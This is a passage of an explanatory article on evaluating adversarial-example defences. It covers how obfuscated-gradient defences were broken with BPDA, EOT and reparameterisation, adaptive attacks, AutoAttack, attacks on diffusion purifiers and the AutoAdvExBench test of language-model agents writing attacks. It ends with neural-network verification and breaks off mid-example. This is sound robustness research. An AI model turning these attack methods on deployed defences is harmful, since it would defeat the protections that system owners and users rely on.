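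Ma, Li and colleagues studied a way to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones, based on a quantity called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). It measures how the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours are spread out. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, then

LID = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹.

The score is 2.9 for two neighbours at distances 1 and 2, but 19 for neighbours at distances 1.8 and 2. It is high when the neighbours are all about equally far away. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial images tended to have higher scores than ordinary ones. They computed the score at every layer of a network and trained a simple classifier on these scores to detect adversarial images.

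They also tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty for a high LID score to the attacker's loss, but this attack never succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explain that the LID formula can be differentiated but its gradient is misleading. An image's nearest neighbours change as the image moves, so a direction that improves its distances to the current neighbours is often wrong for the next ones.

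They avoided the problem by ignoring the detector and attacking the plain classifier until it gave the wrong class with high confidence. With changes to the images limited to 0.015, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the attacked images as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered test images, so it offered almost no protection against the attack.

Ma and colleagues told the attackers that they had intended LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence, so counting it among the broken defences overstates what they had claimed. The result is still relevant to their research question, because it suggests that a high LID score may be a by-product of certain attacks rather than a property of adversarial examples in general.

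### Stochastic gradients

A randomised defence alters the image or the network differently each time it runs. A white-box attacker knows the range of possible alterations but not which one the defence will draw next. Suppose a defence shifts the image left or right with equal probability, and brightening a certain pixel raises the loss by 3 after a left shift but lowers it by 5 after a right shift. An attacker who samples only a left shift will brighten the pixel, even though brightening it lowers the loss by 1 on average.

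Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok developed EOT to handle changes in viewpoint, and it applies here with almost no modification. At each step the attacker averages the gradient over several randomly drawn alterations and follows the mean. The random error in this mean is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so ten draws remove about two thirds of the error of a single draw. The defender now chooses the transformations, which for the turtle came from changes in the camera's viewpoint.

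#### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each photograph from 299 pixels across to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels across. This gave 12,528 possible versions of each photograph. The defence required no retraining and lowered the Inception v3 network's accuracy on clean photographs by only 2.7 percentage points.

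They tested the defence against attackers who knew about the randomness and optimised an image to fool 21 fixed versions of the network at once. Inception v3 kept 32.8% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and 62.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. They called an attack on all 12,528 versions "computationally impossible" and added that it might not converge.

An attacker doesn't need to process all the versions at once, because EOT draws a new sample of them at each step and so doesn't tie the image to any particular 21. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT this way and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at a limit of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten of ten runs. An image that fooled the network in 95% of runs would pass this test only 60% of the time. Every image passed, so most of them must have fooled the network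 in nearly every run.

Xie and colleagues had run a smaller experiment that seemed to favour their defence. They allowed only four positions, a pixel apart, attacked three of them, and tested the resulting examples on the fourth. Accuracy on the fourth was still 70.2% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples rarely carry over from one random pattern to another. More likely, this attack produces fragile examples that a one-pixel shift can undo, because it searches for the smallest change that works.

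Their defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, also came second among 107 entries in the NIPS 2017 defence challenge, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) confirms. The combination scored 0.924, while adversarial training alone scored 0.773. The organisers tested every entry on the same images from 156 attacks, so the score is fair evidence that the defence resists attacks not aimed at any particular defence, but very weak evidence that it resists an attacker who knows how it works.

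#### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon and colleagues put the randomness inside the network. In each layer, their method draws neurons at random, with probability proportional to the size of their outputs. It sets the outputs of all undrawn neurons to zero and scales up the others to compensate. If it makes r draws, a neuron that contributes a share p of the layer's total output is kept with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. According to RobustML, a public list of defences and independent evaluations, they claimed 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 4/255, or about 0.016.

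The method had been tested only with attacks that take a single gradient step, and a step based on one random draw can easily point the wrong way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged ten gradients per step and fixed a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. They reported accuracy of 9% at a limit of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

That result depended on a faulty re-implementation of the defence. Dhillon, who co-developed the defence, and Carlini, who co-developed the attack, published a joint correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The original defence averages the network's output over many runs. Carlini had left this step out of his re-implementation, and he took sole responsibility for the error. Without the averaging, he had to double the number of draws per layer to keep accuracy on clean images near the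 published 83%.

According to the formula for survival, a neuron of average output in a large layer of m neurons survives about 63% of the time when r = m, the setting that Dhillon and colleagues recommended, and about 86% of the time when r = 2m. The faulty copy therefore dropped far fewer neurons, which weakened the defence.

Against the correct version, the 2018 attack produced the target class less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then tried adversarial images made for the same network without pruning, and these worked 70% of the time. This suggested that the undefended network's gradient was a better guide than the defended network's. They therefore used BPDA, keeping the random pruning in the forward pass and leaving it out of the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

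The defence was eventually broken, but the attack published more than two years earlier had not broken it. Attack papers can contain errors just as defence papers can, and the researchers found this one only because both groups had released their code. Dhillon and Carlini also caution against using BPDA to solve every difficulty, because it follows an incorrect gradient and often makes an attack worse unless applied with great care.

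### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run their own search for every image they receive, often with many steps. To differentiate through the search, an attacker has to treat each step as another layer of the network, and the chain rule then multiplies one factor per step. Over a hundred steps, factors of 0.9 would shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while factors of 1.1 would enlarge it nearly 14,000 times.

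One solution is reparameterisation, which means searching over a different set of variables. Suppose a defence replaces every input with the nearest point on a circle. The attacker can describe each point on the circle by an angle z, and write h(z) for the point itself. The defence leaves such a point where it is, so g(h(z)) = h(z), and therefore

f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)).

The attacker can now search over angles with ordinary gradients, without differentiating g. For a real defence, the "circle" is the set of images its search can produce. BPDA is a simpler way to avoid differentiating g when the search returns an image close to its input.

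#### PixelDefend

Song, Kim and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial images are improbable according to a statistical model of natural images. Their defence, PixelDefend, used such a model to replace each input with a more probable image nearby, then passed this "purified" image to an ordinary classifier. They reported that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack. With PixelDefend and an ordinary classifier, accuracy was 46% at a limit of 0.031.

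The PixelDefend paper dismissed attacks through the whole system because they would require too much computation and the gradients would vanish. But a purified image always stays close to the input, so the identity function is a reasonable substitute for purification in the backward pass. Using this substitution, a form of BPDA, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy to 9%, compared with 95% for the classifier on clean images. They counted this as a complete break, which seems fair, since random guessing among ten classes would score 10%. PixelDefend is also the defence for which leaving purification out of both passes did not work at all, presumably because purification repaired any image made without it.

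#### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa's Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network trained to turn lists of random numbers into realistic images. Given an image x of a handwritten digit, the defence searches for the list z whose generated image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. If the generator could produce only ordinary digits, this would remove any adversarial change.

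Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used reparameterisation to look for adversarial examples among the generated digits themselves. They minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where the first term keeps the generated digit close to the original and the second rewards a wrong classification. The attack has to differentiate through the generator only once per step, so nothing vanishes or explodes. It succeeded for every digit, and the average change was only about 1.5 times as large as the change needed to fool an undefended network.

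A defence that always found the closest generated image would leave these examples untouched and misclassify all of them. The real Defense-GAN takes a limited number of search steps from several random starting points and ends up at a slightly different image, which is often enough to undo the attack. The researchers then used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of digits and left 55% accuracy.

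The idea behind Defense-GAN failed, but an imperfection in its search protected the implemented system. That protection may be real, but nobody designed it, and there is no argument that a better attack would fail. In their conference talk, the three researchers challenged the audience to break Defense-GAN fully, because they had only partly broken it.

### The defences that didn't rely on obfuscation

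The other challenge they set was Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which they had not managed to break at all. Adversarial training chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner problem is to find the most damaging permitted change δ to a training image, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce that damage on average. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem, so each training step includes a full attack on the current network, which makes training much slower.

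This procedure does not round, randomise or add a search, so the finished network has ordinary gradients. PGD works on it, and fools it on more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images at a limit of 0.031. Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend, and an independent team that had just broken several other defences could not reduce the network's accuracy below the claimed figure.

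Adversarial training had limits. At the time, researchers had found it difficult to scale to ImageNet, and a network trained only on L-infinity examples gained limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Its claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also lower than the 80% that Buckman and colleagues reported for thermometer encoding, but the attacks later showed that only the adversarial training figure was reliable.

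The ninth paper, by Na and colleagues, proposed cascade adversarial training, a variant of adversarial training that needs less computation. They made adversarial examples for one network with a many-step attack and added them to the training data of a second network, which otherwise used only one-step examples. They tested the second network with a strong attack and claimed just 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not meaningfully lower this figure, but they noted that Mądry and colleagues' version kept more than 70% at the same limit.

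### The nine results together

In the table, the L-infinity limits are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the L2 limits are divided by the number of pixels.

| Defence | Obfuscation | Data and limit | Claimed accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 50% (80% with adversarial training) | 0% (30% with adversarial training) |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | None (not proposed as a defence) | 5% |
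| Input transformations | Shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet, L2 0.005 | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 51% at about half this limit | 0% (0.1% in the corrected test) |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, L2 0.005 | Over 95% for its best version | 55% |
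| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Some of the claimed figures are not comparable with those remaining after the later attacks. The 32.8% for random resizing is Xie and colleagues' lowest result on Inception v3, and it comes from changes of up to 10 brightness steps, compared with 8 in the later attack. Their best network, which also used adversarial training, scored 86.1% against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The Defense-GAN figure comes from a test with no distance limit. For input transformations, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner give the limit as 0.005 in their summary but as a normalised distance of 0.01 in their text.

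Several defence papers had proposed combining their method with adversarial training. The study covers these combinations less thoroughly, and the researchers said in the talk that they had usually not tested them. In the tests they did run, thermometer encoding made an adversarially trained network worse, and PixelDefend did not improve one. They also broke the parts of some defences one at a time, reasoning that several weak defences together are usually not much stronger than the best of them.

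Before publishing, they had reproduced the original claims using the original, weaker attacks, and had shown their results to the defences' authors. These checks should have caught most misunderstandings, but they missed the error in the reimplementation of stochastic activation pruning, because a faulty copy can still reproduce the published accuracy if someone adjusts its settings to match. Dhillon and Carlini remark that the need for a different setting should have raised suspicion.

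### Five warning signs

Most of the broken defences had been tested against gradient attacks, and some of the results already looked odd. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five patterns in such results that should make a researcher doubt that the attack tested the defence properly.

If a one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack, the many-step attack has probably got stuck, because many small steps should be able to do at least as much damage as one large step. Xie and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, left 32.8% accuracy, while the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack left 62.9%. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the Carlini-Wagner attack looked for the smallest possible change while the one-step attack used its full allowance. But the results were a good reason to try a many-step attack with the same allowance.

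When a defence obfuscates gradients, black-box attacks may also beat white-box ones. This is a sign that the white-box attack is weak, because a white-box attacker can always do what a black-box attacker would do. Buckman and colleagues measured 80% accuracy for thermometer encoding against their white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial images made for a different network. They reported this gap before anyone had applied BPDA to the defence. Dhillon and Carlini later used the same sign to find a working attack on stochastic activation pruning.

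An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should eventually succeed, because it could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a truck, which no classifier can be expected to call a dog. If an unlimited attack still fails on some images, its search method is inadequate, and the failure is not evidence of robustness. Samangouei and colleagues' unlimited attack on Defense-GAN fooled their most vulnerable network only 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%. Ma and colleagues' unlimited attack on their LID detector never succeeded.

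Random sampling can also expose a bad gradient. Adversarial examples are usually so rare around an image that random noise misses them. Where a gradient attack has failed, researchers can test 100,000 or more random points within the limit. If any of them fools the network, the gradient attack has missed an adversarial example that random sampling could find.

Finally, an attack should succeed more often when the limit on the change is larger. Every image allowed at a limit of 0.015 is also allowed at 0.031, so the best attack can't do worse at the larger limit, and it normally does much better. The researchers advised plotting accuracy against the size of the change and checking that it falls steadily to zero. By this standard, their own figures for LID are puzzling, because the text gives 2% accuracy at 0.015 and the summary gives 5% at 0.031. Evidently, either one of the two attacks was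 weaker than it could have been or one of the numbers is a misprint.

This last pattern can appear without any defence. On the undefended Inception v3, Xie and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method left 33.2% accuracy with changes of up to 2 brightness steps, 31.1% with 5 and 33.0% with 10. The network's gradients weren't obfuscated, since the many-step attacks reduced its accuracy to 0%. The one-step attack was too crude to benefit from a larger allowance.

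Each of the five signs therefore indicates that an attack is failing, but the researcher still has to find out why and build a better one. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence that the attack works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that the list might not cover every case, and later work confirmed that it isn't a sufficient test.

The maintainers of RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, excluded most designs of this kind from the start. According to the project description on the software index Ecosyste.ms, they accept only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when classifying an image and run no optimisation loop. These rules correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradient. The maintainers say that the excluded designs often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, but they allow an exception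 for defences with concrete provable guarantees.

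## Have later defences withstood attacks designed for them?

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a defence to finish by testing it against an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the completed defence. If the defenders then change anything, the next attacker gets to know about the change too. The three researchers compared this final attack to the test data in a machine learning experiment, which should not be used to build the system.

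In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of defence papers reporting adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen varied defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, although most of the original papers had reported adaptive attacks. They needed no new techniques, so they blamed the way the existing ones had been applied.

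### A detector that expected fragile examples

Roth and colleagues' 2019 defence, "The Odds are Odd", relies on the idea that adversarial examples are more sensitive to noise than ordinary images. The detector adds random noise δ to an image x many times and measures how far the margin m of the predicted class over each rival falls on average:

fall = m(x) − E[ m(x + δ) ].

If the fall exceeds a threshold for any rival class, the detector rejects the image.

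Suppose noise lowers an ordinary image's margin from 6 to an average of 5, a drop of 1. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score for as long as it runs, so its example might have a margin of 30 that drops to 15 under noise. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the boundary between the classes, so its example might have a margin of 0.1 that drops to −5. A threshold of 3 on the size of the drop would catch both adversarial examples.

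Roth and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with EOT, averaging over the noise, but it had little success. EOT keeps the image in the wrong class when noise is added, but PGD still produces an abnormally large margin without noise, so the margin still falls by a large amount once noise is added.

Tramèr and colleagues saw that the attacker needed an example with an ordinary margin. They chose an unaltered image xₜ from another class and used PGD to make the altered image's scores match it, minimising

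‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²,

where z is the list of class scores. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. They then averaged the new objective over the noise with EOT, and the detector caught none. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at the same limit, 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They had chosen the right technique for handling randomness but applied it to the wrong objective.

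The adversarial examples that the final attack produces are robust, since they keep their wrong class and margin under noise. The fragility that Roth and colleagues relied on was a property of two popular attacks.

### A network with deliberately useless gradients

Xiao and colleagues' "k-Winners Take All" (2020) obfuscates gradients on purpose. Each layer passes on only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. If two neurons are almost tied for kth place, a tiny change to the image can swap them, and the next layer receives different signals. The network's scores therefore jump up and down as the image changes.

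For example, suppose that each time a pixel's value rises by 0.001, the correct class's margin increases smoothly by 0.1 and then suddenly drops by 0.3. The gradient reflects only the smooth increase, so an attacker who follows it will lower the pixel's value. But the attacker should raise it, because each full cycle reduces the margin by 0.2.

In their original evaluation, Xiao and colleagues ran PGD for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also tested the defence on adversarial images made for a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally if they start training from different random weights. Xiao and colleagues hadn't tried attacks that query the defended network itself and use its outputs.

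Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction and found that it jumped after changes of less than 0.1%. So at each step they estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations, spread widely enough to smooth out the jumps. After 100 such steps, an adversarially trained network with this defence had 0.16% accuracy, compared with the claimed 50.0%. Adding the defence had removed most of the benefit of adversarial training.

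### What went wrong in the other evaluations

Some of the other failures had mundane causes. One defence combined 0-or-1 answers from many small networks as an error-correcting code. Its implementation took logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing that step helped to reduce accuracy from 57% to below 5%. The defence was originally reported to keep nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.5, which is implausible because that limit lets an attacker turn every image plain grey. For another defence, the original attack stopped after ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%.

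A defence by Yin and colleagues, which trains a separate detector for each class on adversarial examples, was weakened but did not collapse. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive. Yin and colleagues had tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. That objective can improve without the attack getting closer to success, for example if all the detectors' scores rise equally. Attacking one wrong class at a time reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is still well above zero but lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

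Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat most of the language-model defences they tested, so these attacks also work against defences outside the image domain.

### AutoAttack: the same test for everyone

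If each defence needs its own attack, a reader can't easily compare the published robust accuracies of two defences. One may score higher because it is better or because its authors attacked it less competently. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail.

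The first two attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with a step of twice the permitted change. At set intervals, they halve the step and return to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving.

These two attacks use different losses. The first uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and a defence can accidentally prevent this loss from guiding the attack. Suppose again that a network scores "panda" at 5.1 and "gibbon" at 3.8, with the next class at 2.0. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the network's answers, but it brings the probability of "panda" so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to follow.

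The second attack avoids this by using a ratio:

loss = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Here z_y is the correct class's score. The example gives −1.3/3.1, or about −0.42, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change this ratio. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.5% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the ratio attack. AutoAttack uses a version of this loss to target nine wrong classes in turn.

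The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so a defence can't pass just by spoiling its gradients.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks with AutoAttack. Of these, 48 were less accurate than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The difference for the other network was 0.03 points. Nobody had tuned AutoAttack to any of these defences, so many of the original evaluations must have been poor.

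*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks defences using AutoAttack as its standard test. Its maintainers run the test independently of a defence's authors. They also record any lower accuracy found with another attack, since a fixed test can still overestimate robustness.

The k-Winners defence shows that AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robustness. The defence's paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy for the network that Croce and Hein tested. AutoAttack left 18.5%, and most of the reduction below what the gradient attacks achieved on their own came from Square Attack. Croce and colleagues then restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, which left 7.4%. As described above, the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence left almost nothing, although they may have used a different network. AutoAttack did correctly show that the original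 claim was far too high.

AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by over 0.2 points further than the gradient attacks do. This automates the check for one of the five warning signs from 2018, that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one.

### A defence that passes the checklist

Other researchers came to use those five signs as a test, and claimed that a defence that showed none of them didn't obfuscate its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and learns during training how strong the noise should be. Its developers had reported that it passed all five checks.

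Popovic and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with and without noise added to their weights. With changes of up to 4/255 on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the network without noise had 50.9% accuracy under PGD. Adding noise appeared to raise this to 60.6%. But when the attack averaged 25 gradients at each step, as EOT prescribes, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust. In all 16 combinations of network, noise and limit on the changes that they tested, PGD with EOT pushed accuracy below that of the network without noise.

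The checklist missed the problem because the defence weakened the attack only moderately. PGD still did more damage than a one-step attack, though less than it could have done. Results can look plausible when a defence blurs its gradients instead of hiding them completely, which tends to produce absurd results. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist but warn that this may not catch every case.

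### Purification with diffusion models

PixelDefend, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke in 2018, tried to remove adversarial changes from an image before classifying it. The idea was revived with diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to turn noise into a realistic picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) presented a defence called DiffPure, which adds enough random noise to an image to drown out an adversarial change, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

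Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure largely outperformed earlier defences against AutoAttack and other strong attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) puts DiffPure's accuracy under the original adaptive attack at 70.64% on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, compared with about 65% for the best purification methods that didn't use diffusion. Nie and colleagues also acknowledged that purification was too slow for real-time use.

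The defence's slowness also made it hard to test. The usual way to compute a gradient is to store the intermediate results of every denoising step, and dozens of steps soon exhaust a graphics processor's memory. To save memory, Nie and colleagues used the "adjoint method", which reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. However, the result can differ from the gradient of the steps the program actually took.

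*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how several purifiers change clean images. JPEG compression and simple blurring barely change an image, so a BPDA attack can treat them as the identity function in the backward pass. Diffusion purifiers change the image much more, so the same substitution gives poor gradients. A failed BPDA attack on DiffPure was therefore weak evidence that the defence worked.

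Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shortened purifier, which fits in memory because it takes fewer, longer steps. They then attacked the full defence with PGD, using EOT to average over its randomness. This lowered accuracy to 50.1%, whereas attacks using the adjoint method had left it above 70%. They found that PGD with EOT generally beat AutoAttack on these defences, by a wider margin when the purifier added more noise. The attack in *DiffAttack* lowered accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%.

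*ADBM* (2024) removes the approximation. Its attack uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recalculates the others when needed. This gives the full gradient but takes more computing time. The attack takes 200 PGD steps and averages 20 gradients at each. With a purifier of 100 denoising steps, that is 400,000 denoising steps for a single image, not counting the backward passes. DiffPure's accuracy was 90.49% on clean images and 45.83% under this attack. With a denoising method that adds no further randomness, its accuracy under attack was 41.21%, so some of the remaining robustness may come from the difficulty of attacking a random target.

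Three separate attacks had thus put DiffPure between 45% and 51%, far below the first claims but far from zero. A better attack could still lower it, but the computation required discourages people from looking for one. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a much weaker purifier with only nine steps took two days on two data-centre graphics processors, starting from just 64 images.

Researchers also disagree about how to score a defence whose output can vary for the same input, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. The choice of attack can change which type of defence looks better. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) found that purification did better than adversarial training under AutoAttack but worse under PGD with EOT. Accuracy under either attack is an upper bound on a defence's true robust accuracy, so it is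 safer to compare the lower figure for each defence.

Evaluation practice still varied in 2026. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests a new purifier with exact gradients and the same 200 steps and 20 samples, and warns that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of such defences. *NADD* (2026) still relies on the shortened purifier for its gradients. Their accuracy figures are therefore not directly comparable, even where the dataset and perturbation limit match.

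### What has lasted

Adversarial training has held up much better. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a reported accuracy of 47.04% at 8/255, and AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04%. Many researchers have since tried new attacks on this network. By 2021, the two strongest attacks on the leaderboard Mądry and colleagues kept for it left accuracies only 0.03 percentage points apart. Similar attacks may all miss the same adversarial examples, so this agreement doesn't prove that the measured accuracy is close to the true one, but no other early defence has withstood so much testing.

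Adversarial training has also improved. The top CIFAR-10 entry in March 2021 had 66.56% robust accuracy and 92.23% accuracy on clean images. The leading entries were all variants of adversarial training, and their gains came from larger networks, early stopping, averaging the weights over the course of training, and extra training images. The best entry without additional real photographs reached 64.58% robust accuracy. Both robust accuracies are well above DiffPure's accuracy under attack, although these entries used larger networks.

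The weaknesses known in 2018 have persisted. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the newest robust networks come closer to the accuracy of ordinary networks on clean images, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that adversarial training scales poorly to large models and that protection against one kind of change doesn't carry over to others.

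### Can language models do the attacking?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but they wrote before language models could write and run code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models can now automate these attacks. Each task gives an agent (a language model that can run programs and revise its work) a defence's code and a description of the defence, usually the original paper. The agent has to produce adversarial images that defeat the defence. Scoring only requires running the defended network on those images and counting its errors.

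The researchers searched 612,495 papers for defences and kept 211 that had public code and were sufficiently different from one another. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of effort, often because it depended on obsolete software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The researchers added 24 defences from a self-study course, which contains published defences rewritten to be as short and clear as possible.

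In the first version of the study, from March 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences, so success on the exercises did not predict which agent would do better on the real defences. In the version published at ICML 2025, an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences.

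Both sets contain the same kinds of defence, so the gap probably has more to do with the code than with the ideas behind the attacks. Research code is often disorganised and poorly documented, and an agent has to work out how the code matches the paper before it can compute a useful gradient. Some of the defences already had published attacks, but giving the agent the attack paper did not significantly raise its success rate, which suggests that it had trouble carrying out an attack even when it had a description of one.

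Carlini and colleagues caution that a success in the benchmark doesn't prove that a defence is broken, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings. The results also describe models from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what later models can do.

Better agents would fill a gap in the evidence. Breaking a single defence rarely counts as a research contribution, so attackers tend to publish only when they can break many at once. Independent researchers have shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, but the search for the benchmark found 1,652 papers that appeared to propose one. Most of those defences have probably never been tested with an adaptive attack by anyone except their own authors.

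## What can a verifier prove about a region of inputs?

Since few defences ever face an independent attacker, it would help to have evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's skill at attacking. A verifier can provide it by bounding how small the margin of a stated class over each rival can be anywhere in a region R:

smallest margin = min over x in R of [ score of the stated class − score of the rival ].

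The verifier doesn't need to find the exact smallest margin, because any valid lower bound above zero is enough for a proof. If the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere in the region, for example, it doesn't matter whether the true minimum is 0.1 or 3. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because the true minimum could still be positive.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, call a verifier complete if it can compute the exact range of a network's outputs over a region, and incomplete but sound if its bounds are valid but not exact. Given enough time, a complete verifier produces either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete one is much faster but sometimes returns "unknown".

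Exact answers can take a lot of computation because of the ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). If the sign of every neuron's input were fixed, the whole network would reduce to a linear function. It is easy to minimize a linear function over a box by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative. But each neuron whose input can have either sign doubles the number of cases to check, so 300 such neurons could produce 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

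Many of these cases are impossible or easy to rule out, but no known method avoids the rapid growth in their number on every network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard and that complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case. A problem is NP-hard if a method that solved every instance of it quickly could also be used to solve a large family of other problems quickly, none of which has a known fast method.

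One problem in that family is deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and researchers can write such a formula as a ReLU network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 test networks built this way. Each input stands for one true-or-false variable. One output reaches 1 when the formula holds, and a second output becomes positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier can therefore decide whether the formula can be true by deciding whether some input brings the first output to 1 while the second stays at zero or below. Three tools solved all 100 within the time limit, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in many instances.

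### An example with two inputs

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes. One of its neurons receives x₁ + x₂ and another receives x₁ − x₂, and the margin of the attacker's target class over the other class is

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5.

The region is a box in which x₁ runs from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 0.25 to 1. The verifier checks whether the network assigns every point in the box to the target class.

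This example is small enough to solve exactly. The sum x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so the first ReLU has no effect. The difference x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −1 to 0.75, which leaves two cases:

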